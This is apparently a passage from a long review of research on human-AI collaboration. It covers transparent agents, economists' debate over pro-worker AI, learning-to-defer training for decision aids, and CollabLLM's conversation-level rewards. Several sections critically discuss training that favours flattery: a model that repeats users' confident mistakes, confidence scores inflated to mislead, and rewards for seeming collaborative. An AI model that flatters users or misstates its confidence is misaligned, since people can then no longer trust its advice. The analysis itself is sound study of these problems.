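Unger and Narayanan want researchers to build agents that are easier to work with, partly by making their work easier to check. They describe today's agents as black boxes. Developers judge an agent by its final output, and the intermediate steps are often hidden or hard to follow. A "white-box" agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that a person could step in at any point. A lawyer who receives a finished 40-page contract has to work out for herself what the agent assumed. If the agent showed at the start that it had assumed the wrong country's law, she could correct that in a few seconds.

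The main obstacle to building AI that works with people is a lack of data on how people work. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, with no record of the sketches and revisions behind them, may learn to produce another painting but can't take anyone through the steps of making one. Unger and Narayanan therefore want records of how people work in many more professions.

There is some evidence that showing people an agent's choices helps. When a person gives an agent a vague instruction, the agent has to settle the details, and its choices may not suit what the person had in mind. In a study of 48 people doing data analysis, Weld (2026, *Agentic Path Maps*) tested displays of the paths an agent had not taken. Participants rarely thought about alternatives unprompted, but they relied on the AI less uncritically when they could see them. The study is small and covers one kind of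 work. An AI-generated article, Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), reports that two studies of this kind of display, from the University of Washington and Google DeepMind, found less deference but also extra review time or mental effort. That is plausible because, although visible steps make careful checking easier, someone who used to accept the answer without checking will now spend longer on it.

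Nobody can check every step of a long task, so an agent also has to judge which steps need a person's attention. Rathnayake (2026), in *Toward Collaborative AI*, reviewed agents in six fields, including software engineering, drug development and finance, and found that in every field they could carry out tasks competently but often struggled to decide when to pause, change strategy or involve a human. Rathnayake calls for systems that monitor their own thinking and consider their uncertainty before they act. Developing these abilities would also make agents safer to leave unsupervised, so the research could serve either efficiency or partnership.

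An agent's speed also affects how people check its work. If each reply takes 20 minutes, a person can have at most 24 exchanges with the agent in an eight-hour day. They will sensibly hand over larger pieces of work and check them less often, which makes each check longer and lets early mistakes spread. If replies took a few seconds, they could correct the agent as it worked. Unger and Narayanan therefore treat fast response as a research problem in its own right.

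The records that white-box agents need are also useful for replacing people. Unger and Narayanan point out that the companies collecting these records often want to build more black-box agents, and they accuse Meta of studying its own employees to replace them. The problem would remain even if the companies had better intentions. In Brynjolfsson's account, workers have bargaining power because their knowledge is in their heads, but an agent that can explain each step of their work has to learn it from a record that somebody else may own.

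## The case that the economy, not the design, decides what happens to workers

Some economists doubt that anyone can tell from a tool's design whether it will help workers. They think the outcome depends mostly on conditions outside the tool, such as how many people could do the parts of the job the tool doesn't do, and how much more customers buy when the price falls. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu, by contrast, both think developers could help workers by building different tools.

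### When a machine takes over the rare skill

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, answered Brynjolfsson with a model of a job that has two tasks. One requires a rare skill and the other doesn't. Each unit of output needs both, so

$$Y = \min\{y_1, y_2\}$$

where Y is output and y₁ and y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done. In technical support, for example, working out what is wrong with a customer's software might be the rare skill, while most people could learn to explain the fix. Without AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks. A firm could split the job between two people, but it would lose too much in the handover.

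Suppose a skilled worker produces $100 worth of support in two hours, and anyone can earn $60 in that time by working for themselves. Her pay is between $60 and $100, depending on how well she bargains. For every skilled worker there are two unskilled people, who stay self-employed and earn $60.

Then an AI system becomes able to do the diagnosis. Anyone can now spend the full two hours explaining fixes, which would double output to $200. Dividing the job between person and machine wastes 40% of that, leaving $120, and the AI costs 30% of the remainder, leaving $84. If firms compete for workers, everyone earns $84. Each unskilled worker gains $24, and a skilled worker who used to earn $100 loses $16. Three people now work in the trade for every skilled worker who did before, and together they earn $252, up from at most $100. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation.

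The same system does harm if everyone already has the rare skill. It can't bring new workers into the trade, and a worker who could produce $100 alone produces $84 with it. Firms may not adopt the system, but they can use the threat of adopting it to bargain pay down. This situation is known as the Turing Trap. Agrawal and colleagues adapted their model from an earlier one by Acemoglu, who had assumed that all workers were skilled.

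The optimistic result depends on firms competing for workers. Agrawal and colleagues concede that the owners of AI may have enough market power to capture the gains. In the example, pay could then stay at $60, with the owners collecting the other $24 per worker. The result also depends on customers buying the extra output at the old price. The model has no demand curve, so output can rise from $100 to $360 without the price falling. In a real market, the price of support would fall unless customers wanted 3.6 times as much of it.

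Taxis are the clearest real-world example. Since 1865, London's drivers have had to memorise the city's streets, which takes most of them three to four years. Phones made that skill unnecessary. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same events but decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker. According to their endnotes, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. That is a 170% increase in the number of drivers, although their main text gives around 60%. They agree that the newcomers benefited and now vastly outnumber the old drivers. The two teams therefore disagree mainly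 about how to weigh a gain for millions of newcomers against a loss for the people who had the skill.

The same could happen in medicine. An AI system that diagnosed patients well could make the core skill of 760,000 American physicians and surgeons, whose median income is over $200,000, less valuable. It could also let three million registered nurses do better-paid work, if the law allowed them to use it.

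Agrawal and colleagues add that augmentation can widen inequality. The personal computer came out of Engelbart's tradition, yet it raised the pay of educated workers and displaced clerks and bookkeepers. Agrawal and colleagues admit that many people would call this automation. The computer is therefore weak evidence against augmentation, but it supports their complaint that the labels "automation" and "augmentation" are hard to apply.

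They still see a role for design. They suggest that engineers find the skills that earn outsized incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. This goal conflicts with Acemoglu's because it would deliberately make expensive expertise less scarce.

### Whether expertise can be both common and valuable

Gans returned to the subject in 2026 to criticise the paper in which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson defined pro-worker AI. Their definition requires a tool to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. Gans objects that a tool can't easily do both, because spreading expertise makes it less scarce.

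Gans compares such tools with his own job, teaching. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and universal schooling took away their advantage. Under the definition, schools would have mixed effects on workers, yet he can't recall anyone objecting to them on those grounds.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Acemoglu and colleagues rate tools that level expertise as ambiguous rather than bad, and they say a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. People who learn to read also keep that skill when they change employers, whereas a technician who can diagnose faults only with an AI system loses the ability when the company cancels its subscription.

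New tasks avoid the paradox for a while because they raise demand for expertise without anyone restricting its supply. But once the trainees who used AMT Liftoff are established spacecraft mechanics, a better version of the tool will bring them new competitors. Acemoglu and colleagues foresee this and say that it worries them less. That makes it harder to see why the new competition veteran aircraft mechanics face should count against the AMT Assistant.

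Gans's more practical objection is that nobody can forecast how a tool will affect workers. Acemoglu and colleagues are helping to develop an AI assistant that would show teachers what each pupil finds difficult, and they suggest that schools using it might want to hire more teachers. Gans would like that to happen, but points out that the assistant might instead let many more people teach well, which would make teachers' expertise less scarce.

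### How much more people buy

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that the forecast depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Fertiliser makes farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks, so economists would class it as augmentation. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so fertiliser reduces the number of workers the farm sector needs.

Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 2%. Suppose a tool cuts the labour in each unit of a product by 40% and costs almost nothing. If labour is half the cost of the product and competition makes firms pass on the whole saving, the price falls by 20%. With a constant elasticity ε, employment changes by the factor

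$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}} = 0.6 \times 0.8^{-\varepsilon}$$

The 0.6 is the labour still needed per unit, and the other term is the growth in sales.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −33% |
| 1 | +25% | −25% |
| 2 | +56% | −6% |
| 2.3 | +67% | about zero |
| 3 | +95% | +17% |

The formula gives the same number of jobs however the tool saves labour. The hours per unit fall by 40% whether the tool takes over tasks that used to fill 40% of the hours (automation) or lets people do every task two-thirds faster (augmentation).

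The break-even elasticity of 2.3 depends on labour's share of the cost. If labour were the whole cost, the price would fall by 40% and employment would rise at any elasticity above 1. If labour were only a fifth, the price would fall by 8% and the break-even elasticity would be about 6. If the firm faced no competition and kept the saving as profit, sales would not grow and it would need 40% less labour.

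A 40% saving is large compared with most workplace results. A review cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found productivity gains of 15–30% in most workplace experiments, equivalent to 13–23% less labour per unit. If labour makes up half of costs, the break-even elasticity for gains of that size is still about 2.1. But the calculation covers only one trade, and customers who save money on one product can spend it on others, which creates work elsewhere.

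Nineteenth-century weaving shows how large the response can be. Bessen (2015) recounts in *Toil and Technology* that power looms automated 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weaving jobs grew. Since each yard took a fiftieth of the labour it had before, factories must have been selling more than fifty times as much cloth.

Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, followed American textiles, steel and cars over two centuries and found that automation first increased employment in these industries and later reduced it. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, a column on the same research, explains why. When cloth is expensive, many people want more than they can afford, so sales rise sharply when automation lowers the price. Once most people have enough clothes, a further price cut adds few sales. Trade accounts for some of the later job losses, but the pattern is good evidence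 for Tadepalli's view, since automation had opposite effects at different times in the same industry.

To use this, a developer would have to know how demand will respond in each trade. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), researchers do not know which jobs will have growing demand.

### Cash machines and banking apps

Bank tellers have experienced both outcomes. Between 1988 and 2004, as cash machines spread, the number of tellers in an average American urban branch fell from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, and Bessen reports that banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Together these figures imply about 7% fewer urban tellers, so the new branches replaced most of the jobs that the machines removed. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, as Autor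 noted in a passage quoted by Oks (2026) in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*.

Then customers began to bank on their phones. The number of American branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, according to Rajesh Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*. They found that banks closed branches faster in areas where customers shopped around for interest rates. Such customers also tend to be comfortable with digital banking. In recent years banks closed about 5% of branches a year in the most rate-sensitive areas and less than 2% in the least sensitive.

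Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. Oks, who counts only full-time tellers, finds a steeper fall, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that another 13% of all teller jobs will disappear by 2035, partly because customers can deposit cheques by phone. Some accounts still leave out this decline. In March 2026, AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* cited cash machines as an example of a supposed job-killer that had created new kinds of work.

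Tadepalli argues that the cash machine imitated a worker but did tellers little harm, while the iPhone imitated nobody, fits Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of a pro-worker technology, and put tellers out of work. He overstates the contrast, because a banking app that accepts a photograph of a cheque also automates a teller's task. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, whereas apps gave customers less reason to visit them. That difference comes from the technology as much as from the economy, though knowing that both automated tellers' tasks would not have helped anyone predict it.

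### What the design still decides

Growing demand helps workers only while making the product still requires their labour. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for cheaper output to create jobs in an occupation: demand must respond strongly to price, and technology must be a poor substitute for labour. In the example above, a tool that cut labour per unit by 90% instead of 40% would raise the break-even elasticity from 2.3 to about 3.9. At 99% it would be 6.7, and at 100% no increase in demand would save any jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about a robot that installs electrical cable. Orders might rise sharply as the price fell, but electricians would get none of the extra work. A company's decision to try to remove the last human step therefore matters to workers, however customers respond.

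Design also affects which skills stay scarce. Suppose a repair technician spends 40% of her hours on paperwork and another 40% on diagnosing faults. A tool that took over either task would cut labour per unit by 40%, so the formula gives the same number of jobs in both cases. But the job still requires a trained technician if the tool does the paperwork, whereas a novice may be able to do it for lower pay if the tool does the diagnosis.

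Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that might write the stories. British weavers had no such bargaining power in the early decades of the nineteenth century, when their earnings fell by two-thirds even as factory weaving jobs multiplied. The mills hired mainly children and unmarried women at low pay. The demand formula covers only the number of jobs, so it doesn't measure changes like these in pay and conditions.

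The two camps would sometimes approve of the same design. In 2024, a Chinese delivery platform gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that turned their typed messages into speech and customers' replies into text. Before that, these couriers had completed fewer orders and received more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed the gap in reviews. Acemoglu and colleagues call it pro-worker because it made the couriers' other skills more valuable. It also fits Agrawal and colleagues' model, because a machine took over the one task that had held these workers back.

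Acemoglu and colleagues' comparison of Empowerment Companion with Amazon Flex is less helpful to their side. Empowerment Companion, which a start-up built with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, might show a cleaner a video on removing a grease stain. It also sends her back if the finished job doesn't meet the contract, so it monitors workers, as Flex does. Although the technology is similar, Acemoglu and colleagues call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker, because it is meant to build workers' confidence and autonomy, while Flex is apparently meant to control them.

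This comparison mostly supports Gans and Tadepalli. If an employer can turn a coach into a supervisor without changing much of the software, nobody can certify the software as good for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues nearly concede this when they describe pro-worker AI as a distinct vision for using technology, not a distinct technology. But the comparison doesn't show that the economy decides what happens to workers. The employer decides whether a camera is used to teach a cleaner or to discipline her, by choosing what to measure and what to do with the results. Customers' demand for clean floors or parcels has nothing to do with that choice.

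The remaining defence of steering is that it only has to work on average. Suppose tools that leave the expert tasks to people raise demand for trained workers in 60 trades out of 100, and tools that take over those tasks raise it in 40. Nobody could promise that a particular trade would gain, but a funder who backed the first kind across all 100 trades would expect 20 more to benefit than if they had backed the second. Autor claimed no more than this at a February 2026 panel. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) quotes him as favouring "steering it modestly", towards what seems socially beneficial, "to the degree we can".

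Gans and Tadepalli have shown that single cases are hard to predict, but steering could still work on average. It would require a design feature that shifts the odds and that someone can recognise before the tool is in use. New tasks have long supported labour's share of income, which is encouraging, but economists identified those tasks afterwards, from the jobs people ended up doing. A public body that wanted to subsidise tools that create new tasks would have to identify those tools in advance.

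## Training a decision aid for its own accuracy or for the accuracy of the pair

It is easier to test whether the developer's objective changes a tool than to predict what the tool will do to a whole trade, and decision aids are the simplest place to start. A decision aid advises a person who makes the final decision. For example, a model might estimate the chance that a tissue slide contains cancer, while a pathologist makes the diagnosis. The developer can train the model to be right as often as possible, or to make the pathologist right as often as possible.

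### Two losses

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far a model's answers are from the correct ones. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, set out the two objectives side by side. The usual loss scores the model alone:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(m(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of N training cases, $y_i$ is its correct answer, $m(x_i)$ is the model's advice and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The team loss scores the final decision:

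$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i,\, m(x_i),\, h(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The new terms are $h(x_i)$, the person's own judgement, and $f$, a rule for how the person combines that judgement with the advice. A developer needs only cases and correct answers to compute the usual loss, but also needs a model of the person to compute the team loss.

The two losses can favour different models because some advice has no effect. Suppose a doctor always ignores the model's advice about children. The model's mistakes about children then raise the usual loss but not the team loss. If the model is too simple to do well on every patient, training on the team loss will make it worse on children and better on adults.

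### A less accurate model can be the better partner

Suppose a person working alone is right on 80% of cases. Model A is right on 90%, but it gives no usable sign of when it is wrong. The person does best by accepting all its answers, since overriding some at random would replace them with answers that are right only 80% of the time. The pair is therefore right on 90% of cases.

Model B is right on only 85% of cases, but it has an informative confidence score. It is right 97% of the time on the 70% of cases where it is confident, and 57% of the time on the rest. If the person accepts the confident answers and decides the other cases alone, the pair's accuracy is

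$$0.70 \times 97\% + 0.30 \times 80\% = 91.9\%$$

This advantage is easily lost, because with B the person has to handle 30 of every 100 cases to get 1.9 more right answers. B is the better choice only if the person's time on each of those cases is worth less than about 6% of the value of a correct answer. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, complain that research on human-AI pairs tends to ignore both the size of such gains and what it takes to achieve them.

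The person also has to be right on at least 74% of B's unsure cases. Averaging 80% overall doesn't guarantee this, because cases that confuse a model may well confuse people too. If the person accepts more than about 28% of B's unsure answers without checking them, the pair's accuracy falls below 90%.

A's problem is that nobody can tell which of its answers to doubt. If the person and the model make mistakes independently, at least one of them is right on 98% of cases with A and 97% with B. A referee who always picked the right answer when there was one would therefore do slightly better with A. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that a pair that only chooses between its members' answers can never beat such a referee, although it can beat its better member on average. How close the pair gets to the referee depends on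 how well it can tell whose answer is wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, likewise consider it crucial that people know when the AI errs.

The example is also unfair to A, since models trained for accuracy usually come with a confidence score. If A were right on 98% of the 80% of cases where it was confident, and on 58% of the others, it would still average 90%, but the pair would now reach 94.4%. To justify training on the team loss, researchers therefore have to show that the resulting model does better than an accurate model with a good confidence score.

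### Training a model to hand over cases

Earlier research had produced models that could decline to answer, at a fixed penalty for each refusal. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss incurred by whoever decides next, and called the result learning to defer. They give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. With a fixed penalty, the model would pass those cases to a doctor, but it should answer them itself if the doctor is even worse at them.

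Madras and colleagues tested this on US court records, using them to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They simulated an inconsistent judge by reversing 30% of the judge's predictions for younger defendants. This made the judge less accurate overall than the model, but the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone, because the model learned to pass fewer younger defendants to the judge. However, they also told the simulated judge which defendants went on to reoffend violently, which is part of the outcome being predicted and which no real judge could know.

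Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, used answers that real people had given. Their system can consult a person about any case, but each consultation carries a penalty. The usual method trains the model for accuracy and then sets a rule for when to consult. Wilder and colleagues trained the model and the rule together, so that the model could be less accurate on cases it would hand over. On images from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies, this reduced the total penalty for errors and consultations by an average of 39% with the simplest network and 9% with a larger one.

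They also tried joint training on 127 slides of lymph nodes that pathologists had checked for breast cancer under time pressure. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. A separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors on it. In exchange, the joint model did worse on slides that pathologists almost always got right. The joint model thus did best where pathologists struggled, as a model meant to complement them should, but the group contains only about 13 slides, and the total loss fell by only 2%.

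Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, made the training more practical. They wanted to minimise the pair's error rate,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[m(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0] \;+\; \mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big]$$

where r(x) is 1 if the system hands the case to the person and 0 if the model answers. Standard training can't minimise this directly, because a small change to the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treated "defer" as one more possible label. If the person got a training case right, the network earns credit for choosing either the correct label or "defer". If the person got it wrong, only the correct label earns credit. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method finds the best possible division of labour.

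They compared their method with a separate approach, which trains a model for accuracy, separately estimates how often the expert is right, and lets whichever has the higher confidence decide. On a standard set of small photographs, with a simulated expert, their method was about one percentage point more accurate on average. The gap was much larger when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images, the pair reached 70.1% accuracy with their method and 62.3% with the separate approach. In another test, they simulated a typical human annotator from real people's labels. The annotator alone was right on 95.2% of images, and the pair was right on 95.1% with the separate approach and 96.3% with their method.

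Higher accuracy for the pair can hide other harms. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 when the separate approach combined them. Their own method did not do significantly better.

### When special training stops helping

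Mozannar and Sontag also proved that if the model can learn any pattern and has unlimited data, the best model for the pair is the ordinary, most accurate one, which limits the case for the team loss. When the model has to answer, the best answer is always the most probable label, regardless of who else is available. Only the rule for handing over cases has to take the person into account.

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, worked out how quickly the benefit shrinks. They measured the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. If the classifier has dimension $d_H$ and the deferral rule has dimension $d_R$, and the developer chooses both families well, the most that separate training can lose compared with joint training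 lies between

$$\frac{1}{d_H+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d_R}{d_H}$$

With a deferral rule of dimension 5, this worst-case loss is between 1 and 5 percentage points for a classifier of dimension 100, and between 0.1 and 0.5 points for one of dimension 1,000. This fits the experiments, in which joint training helped most with simple networks and small datasets. Today's large models are far more flexible than the networks in these studies, so training them around a particular person probably adds less. Separate training can also use the many labelled cases that no expert has judged.

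Researchers have since extended the method. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes versions that choose among several experts or predict quantities instead of labels. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to choosing actions. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proves that finding the best combination is computationally hard even with simple linear models, and that earlier methods can fail to find it. It also gives an exact algorithm.

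### When the person chooses whether to take the advice

In all these systems, the software decides which cases reach the person. With an ordinary decision aid, the person sees the advice every time and can ignore it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied this arrangement. In their model, a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving a case without the advice costs a further λ points of effort. A rational person who is right with probability *a* will accept the advice only if the model's confidence is at least

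$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

Bansal and colleagues trained models to raise the expected score of the person and model together, instead of the models' own accuracy. The person ignores the model when its confidence is below a threshold, so its accuracy in those cases doesn't matter. The threshold is 75% if the person never makes mistakes, a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and deciding without the model loses 0.5 points for effort.

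Training for the pair worked on a dataset invented to illustrate the problem. A linear model lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy, yet the pair's actual score rose from 0.59 to 0.65. On four real datasets, covering loans, reoffending and deaths in hospital, expected scores mostly rose, but the scores that pairs would actually have earned fell on all four with both types of model tested. On the hospital data, for example, the actual score fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The paper therefore shows that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, but it does not show how to train a better one for real work.

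Bansal and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the score they trained on and the score they wanted to improve. The training formula may explain this mismatch, because it values each piece of advice by the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the model is 80% confident on a group of cases and is right on 80% of them. Someone who accepts its advice earns an average of 0.60 points, more than the 0.50 they would earn by solving the cases themselves. The formula scores this advice at only 0.36, so training favours leaving these cases to the person. Training can also raise the formula's score to 0.60 by making the model 100% confident in the same answers, which would mislead anyone who trusted its confidence.

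Something like this may have happened on one of the loan datasets. The retrained model was never confident enough for the person to accept its advice, and the pair's actual score fell from 0.575 to 0.500, the score the person would get without a model. Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively for the linear models with the best actual score, using simplified versions of the data. On new cases from the real datasets, the gains were at most 0.007, and there was a loss on two of the four datasets.

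### Advice that agrees and advice that corrects

Bansal and colleagues assumed that people trust a model as much as its confidence warrants. Amin and colleagues start from evidence that trust depends heavily on whether the model agrees with people's own judgement. When advice contradicts people on cases where they feel sure, they become less willing to follow it on other cases, even if the advice was right. A model that specialises in cases people handle badly may perform poorly on the cases they find easy, and so lose their trust before it can help.

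In their model of behaviour, people ignore the advice when they feel confident. When they don't, they follow it with probability

$$r = 1 - D$$

where D is how often the model disagrees with them on the confident cases. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions, feels confident about half of them, and is right on 90% of those and 50% of the rest. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Model | Right on confident cases | Right on unsure cases | Chance the person follows it when unsure | Accuracy of the pair |
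|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right where the person is confident | 100% | 80% | 90% | 83.5% |
| Copies the person where they are confident | 90% | 80% | 100% | 85% |
| Specialises in the unsure cases | 50% | 90% | 50% | 80% |

The pair does worst with the specialist, even though the specialist performs best on the cases where the person needs help. The pair does best with the model that repeats the person's confident mistakes, because under these assumptions correcting them only reduces the person's trust. Even with unlimited data, the team loss here favours a different model from the usual loss.

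This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a partnership objective to leave people better informed. Developers of conversational assistants face a similar temptation when they reward a model for pleasing its users. But the result assumes that people never listen when they feel sure. If the person in the example accepted more than 30% of the corrections to their confident mistakes, the model that was always right in those cases would be the better partner.

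Amin and colleagues propose using two models. One learns to agree with people where they are confident, and the other learns to be right where people are unsure. The system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. They tested this on photographs of everyday objects that people recognise easily, such as petrol pumps and parachutes, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. They simulated the people using a pilot study with 4,644 human labels. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time on their own.

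| Training | Model alone | Person with model | Synergy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 69.9% | 69.1% | −0.7 |
| Agree where people are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% | −4.4 |
| Be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% | +4.9 |
| Team loss | 65.0% | 70.9% | +5.8 |
| Two models with switching | 82.6% | 75.1% | −7.5 |

Training a single model on the team loss made it less accurate than the standard model but more useful to the simulated people. The two-model system produced the best decisions, and Amin and colleagues present it as the solution to the conflict. But that system would have been right 82.6% of the time without the person, so on accuracy alone the best policy would be to remove the person. The researchers had also stopped training the individual models early, at around human-level accuracy, to leave room for a human contribution. The experiment is decent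 evidence that agreement and correction can conflict within one small model, but weaker evidence that people should keep the final say once a developer has resolved that conflict.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Every team loss relies on an assumption about how a person will behave, and most of the assumptions in these studies are crude. Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every case, weighs costs rationally and treats the model's confidence as accurate. They warn that following such a policy in real settings could be dangerous, because a confident model can still fail in unexpected ways. None of these studies included people using the finished system. Amin and colleagues note that in experiments that did pair people with AI, the pair routinely did worse than the better of the two alone.

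Even something as simple as a person's accuracy takes many cases to measure. In the two-model example, B's advantage disappears if the person is right on 74% of the cases B is unsure about, instead of 80%. To measure that accuracy to within six points, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 170 of these cases with known answers. B is unsure on only 30% of cases, so the developer would have to collect nearly 600 cases for each person who will use the system.

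People also change as they learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, see this as an opportunity because it can improve the pair. But a model trained around a person's weaknesses can become outdated when that person learns, or when a software update changes which answers deserve trust. Ferrario and colleagues point out that researchers know little about how well a pair's advantage survives either kind of change.

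Staff turnover is a more predictable problem. The jointly trained cancer model of Wilder and colleagues did worse on slides that pathologists almost never got wrong. If a hospital replaced those pathologists with trainees who did get them wrong, the model would be weak on the same slides as the trainees. Charusaie and colleagues suggest that the system learn about a new radiologist from their opinions on a few carefully chosen X-rays. Madras and colleagues would train on decisions from many people, in the hope that a newcomer will make similar mistakes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary while the system is still learning.

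A developer can avoid part of the problem by training the model for accuracy and giving it a reliable confidence score. The score describes the model, so it stays valid when a different person reads it, as long as the cases don't change. The hospital still has to decide which cases its pathologists should handle, but it can adjust the confidence threshold for new staff without retraining the model.

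## How the training objective changes the behaviour of assistants and agents

A decision aid advises once per case, so a developer can score it one case at a time. An assistant helping someone write a speech takes many steps, as does an agent working on a program while its user keeps adding requirements. The benefit of a good step may not appear until much later, so it also matters whether the training objective scores each reply immediately or scores what the person has at the end.

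### Why a reward for the next reply favours answering

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare possible replies and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce replies like those they chose. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes that the conversations people compare differ only in the assistant's last message.

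Suppose someone asks for a speech for a colleague's retirement. One possible reply is a complete speech, and another asks how well the speaker knows the colleague. A rater who sees only these two replies will probably prefer the speech because the other reply offers only a question, even though that question might have led to a much better speech two messages later. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that developers train language models mainly to answer, with little guidance on when to ask.

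In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one immediately, but its function also converted the text to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. An alternative reply first asked about the user's software and preferences. A language model rating the replies for helpfulness preferred the finished function. A test of the code gave both replies zero, because the function was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher only when the researchers simulated the next few messages and scored the result.

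### Scoring the whole conversation

CollabLLM is a training method built on that last step. For each reply the model might give, the researchers estimate how the conversation will turn out. They score a conversation by

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda n,\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

where S measures success at the task, such as the share of tests that a program passes. The second term is a penalty for length, with n the number of tokens (short pieces of text) and λ the size of the penalty, which can't exceed 1. The last term is a language model's rating of how interactive and engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1.

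Suppose a user wants an article. If the assistant drafts it immediately, the final article might score 0.5, with a length penalty of 0.4 and an interactivity rating of 0.3, for a total of 0.4. If the assistant first asks about the tone, the final article might score 0.6, with a penalty of 0.3 and a rating of 0.7, for a total of 1.0. Asking first scores higher, and two-thirds of the difference comes from the interactivity rating, so the formula rewards a conversation for feeling collaborative as well as for producing a good article.

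To estimate what would happen after each reply, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user, giving it a goal and telling it to write in the style of the user's earlier messages. The simulator and the assistant then continued the conversation for a few turns, and the average score of these continuations became the reward for the reply. Simulating two turns ahead balanced accuracy and cost well.

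Wu and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In one version, they built conversations from the highest-scoring replies and trained the model to imitate them. In another, they trained it to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). "Online" versions continued training on replies the model produced as it learned. The table compares online DPO with the original model, both with and without an instruction to ask questions.

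| Simulated test | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: interactivity (0–100) | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity (0–100) | 44 | 46 | 60 |

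The researchers report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% relative to the better baseline, from absolute gains of between 1.8 and 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, which is unsurprising because the reward included a rating of it.

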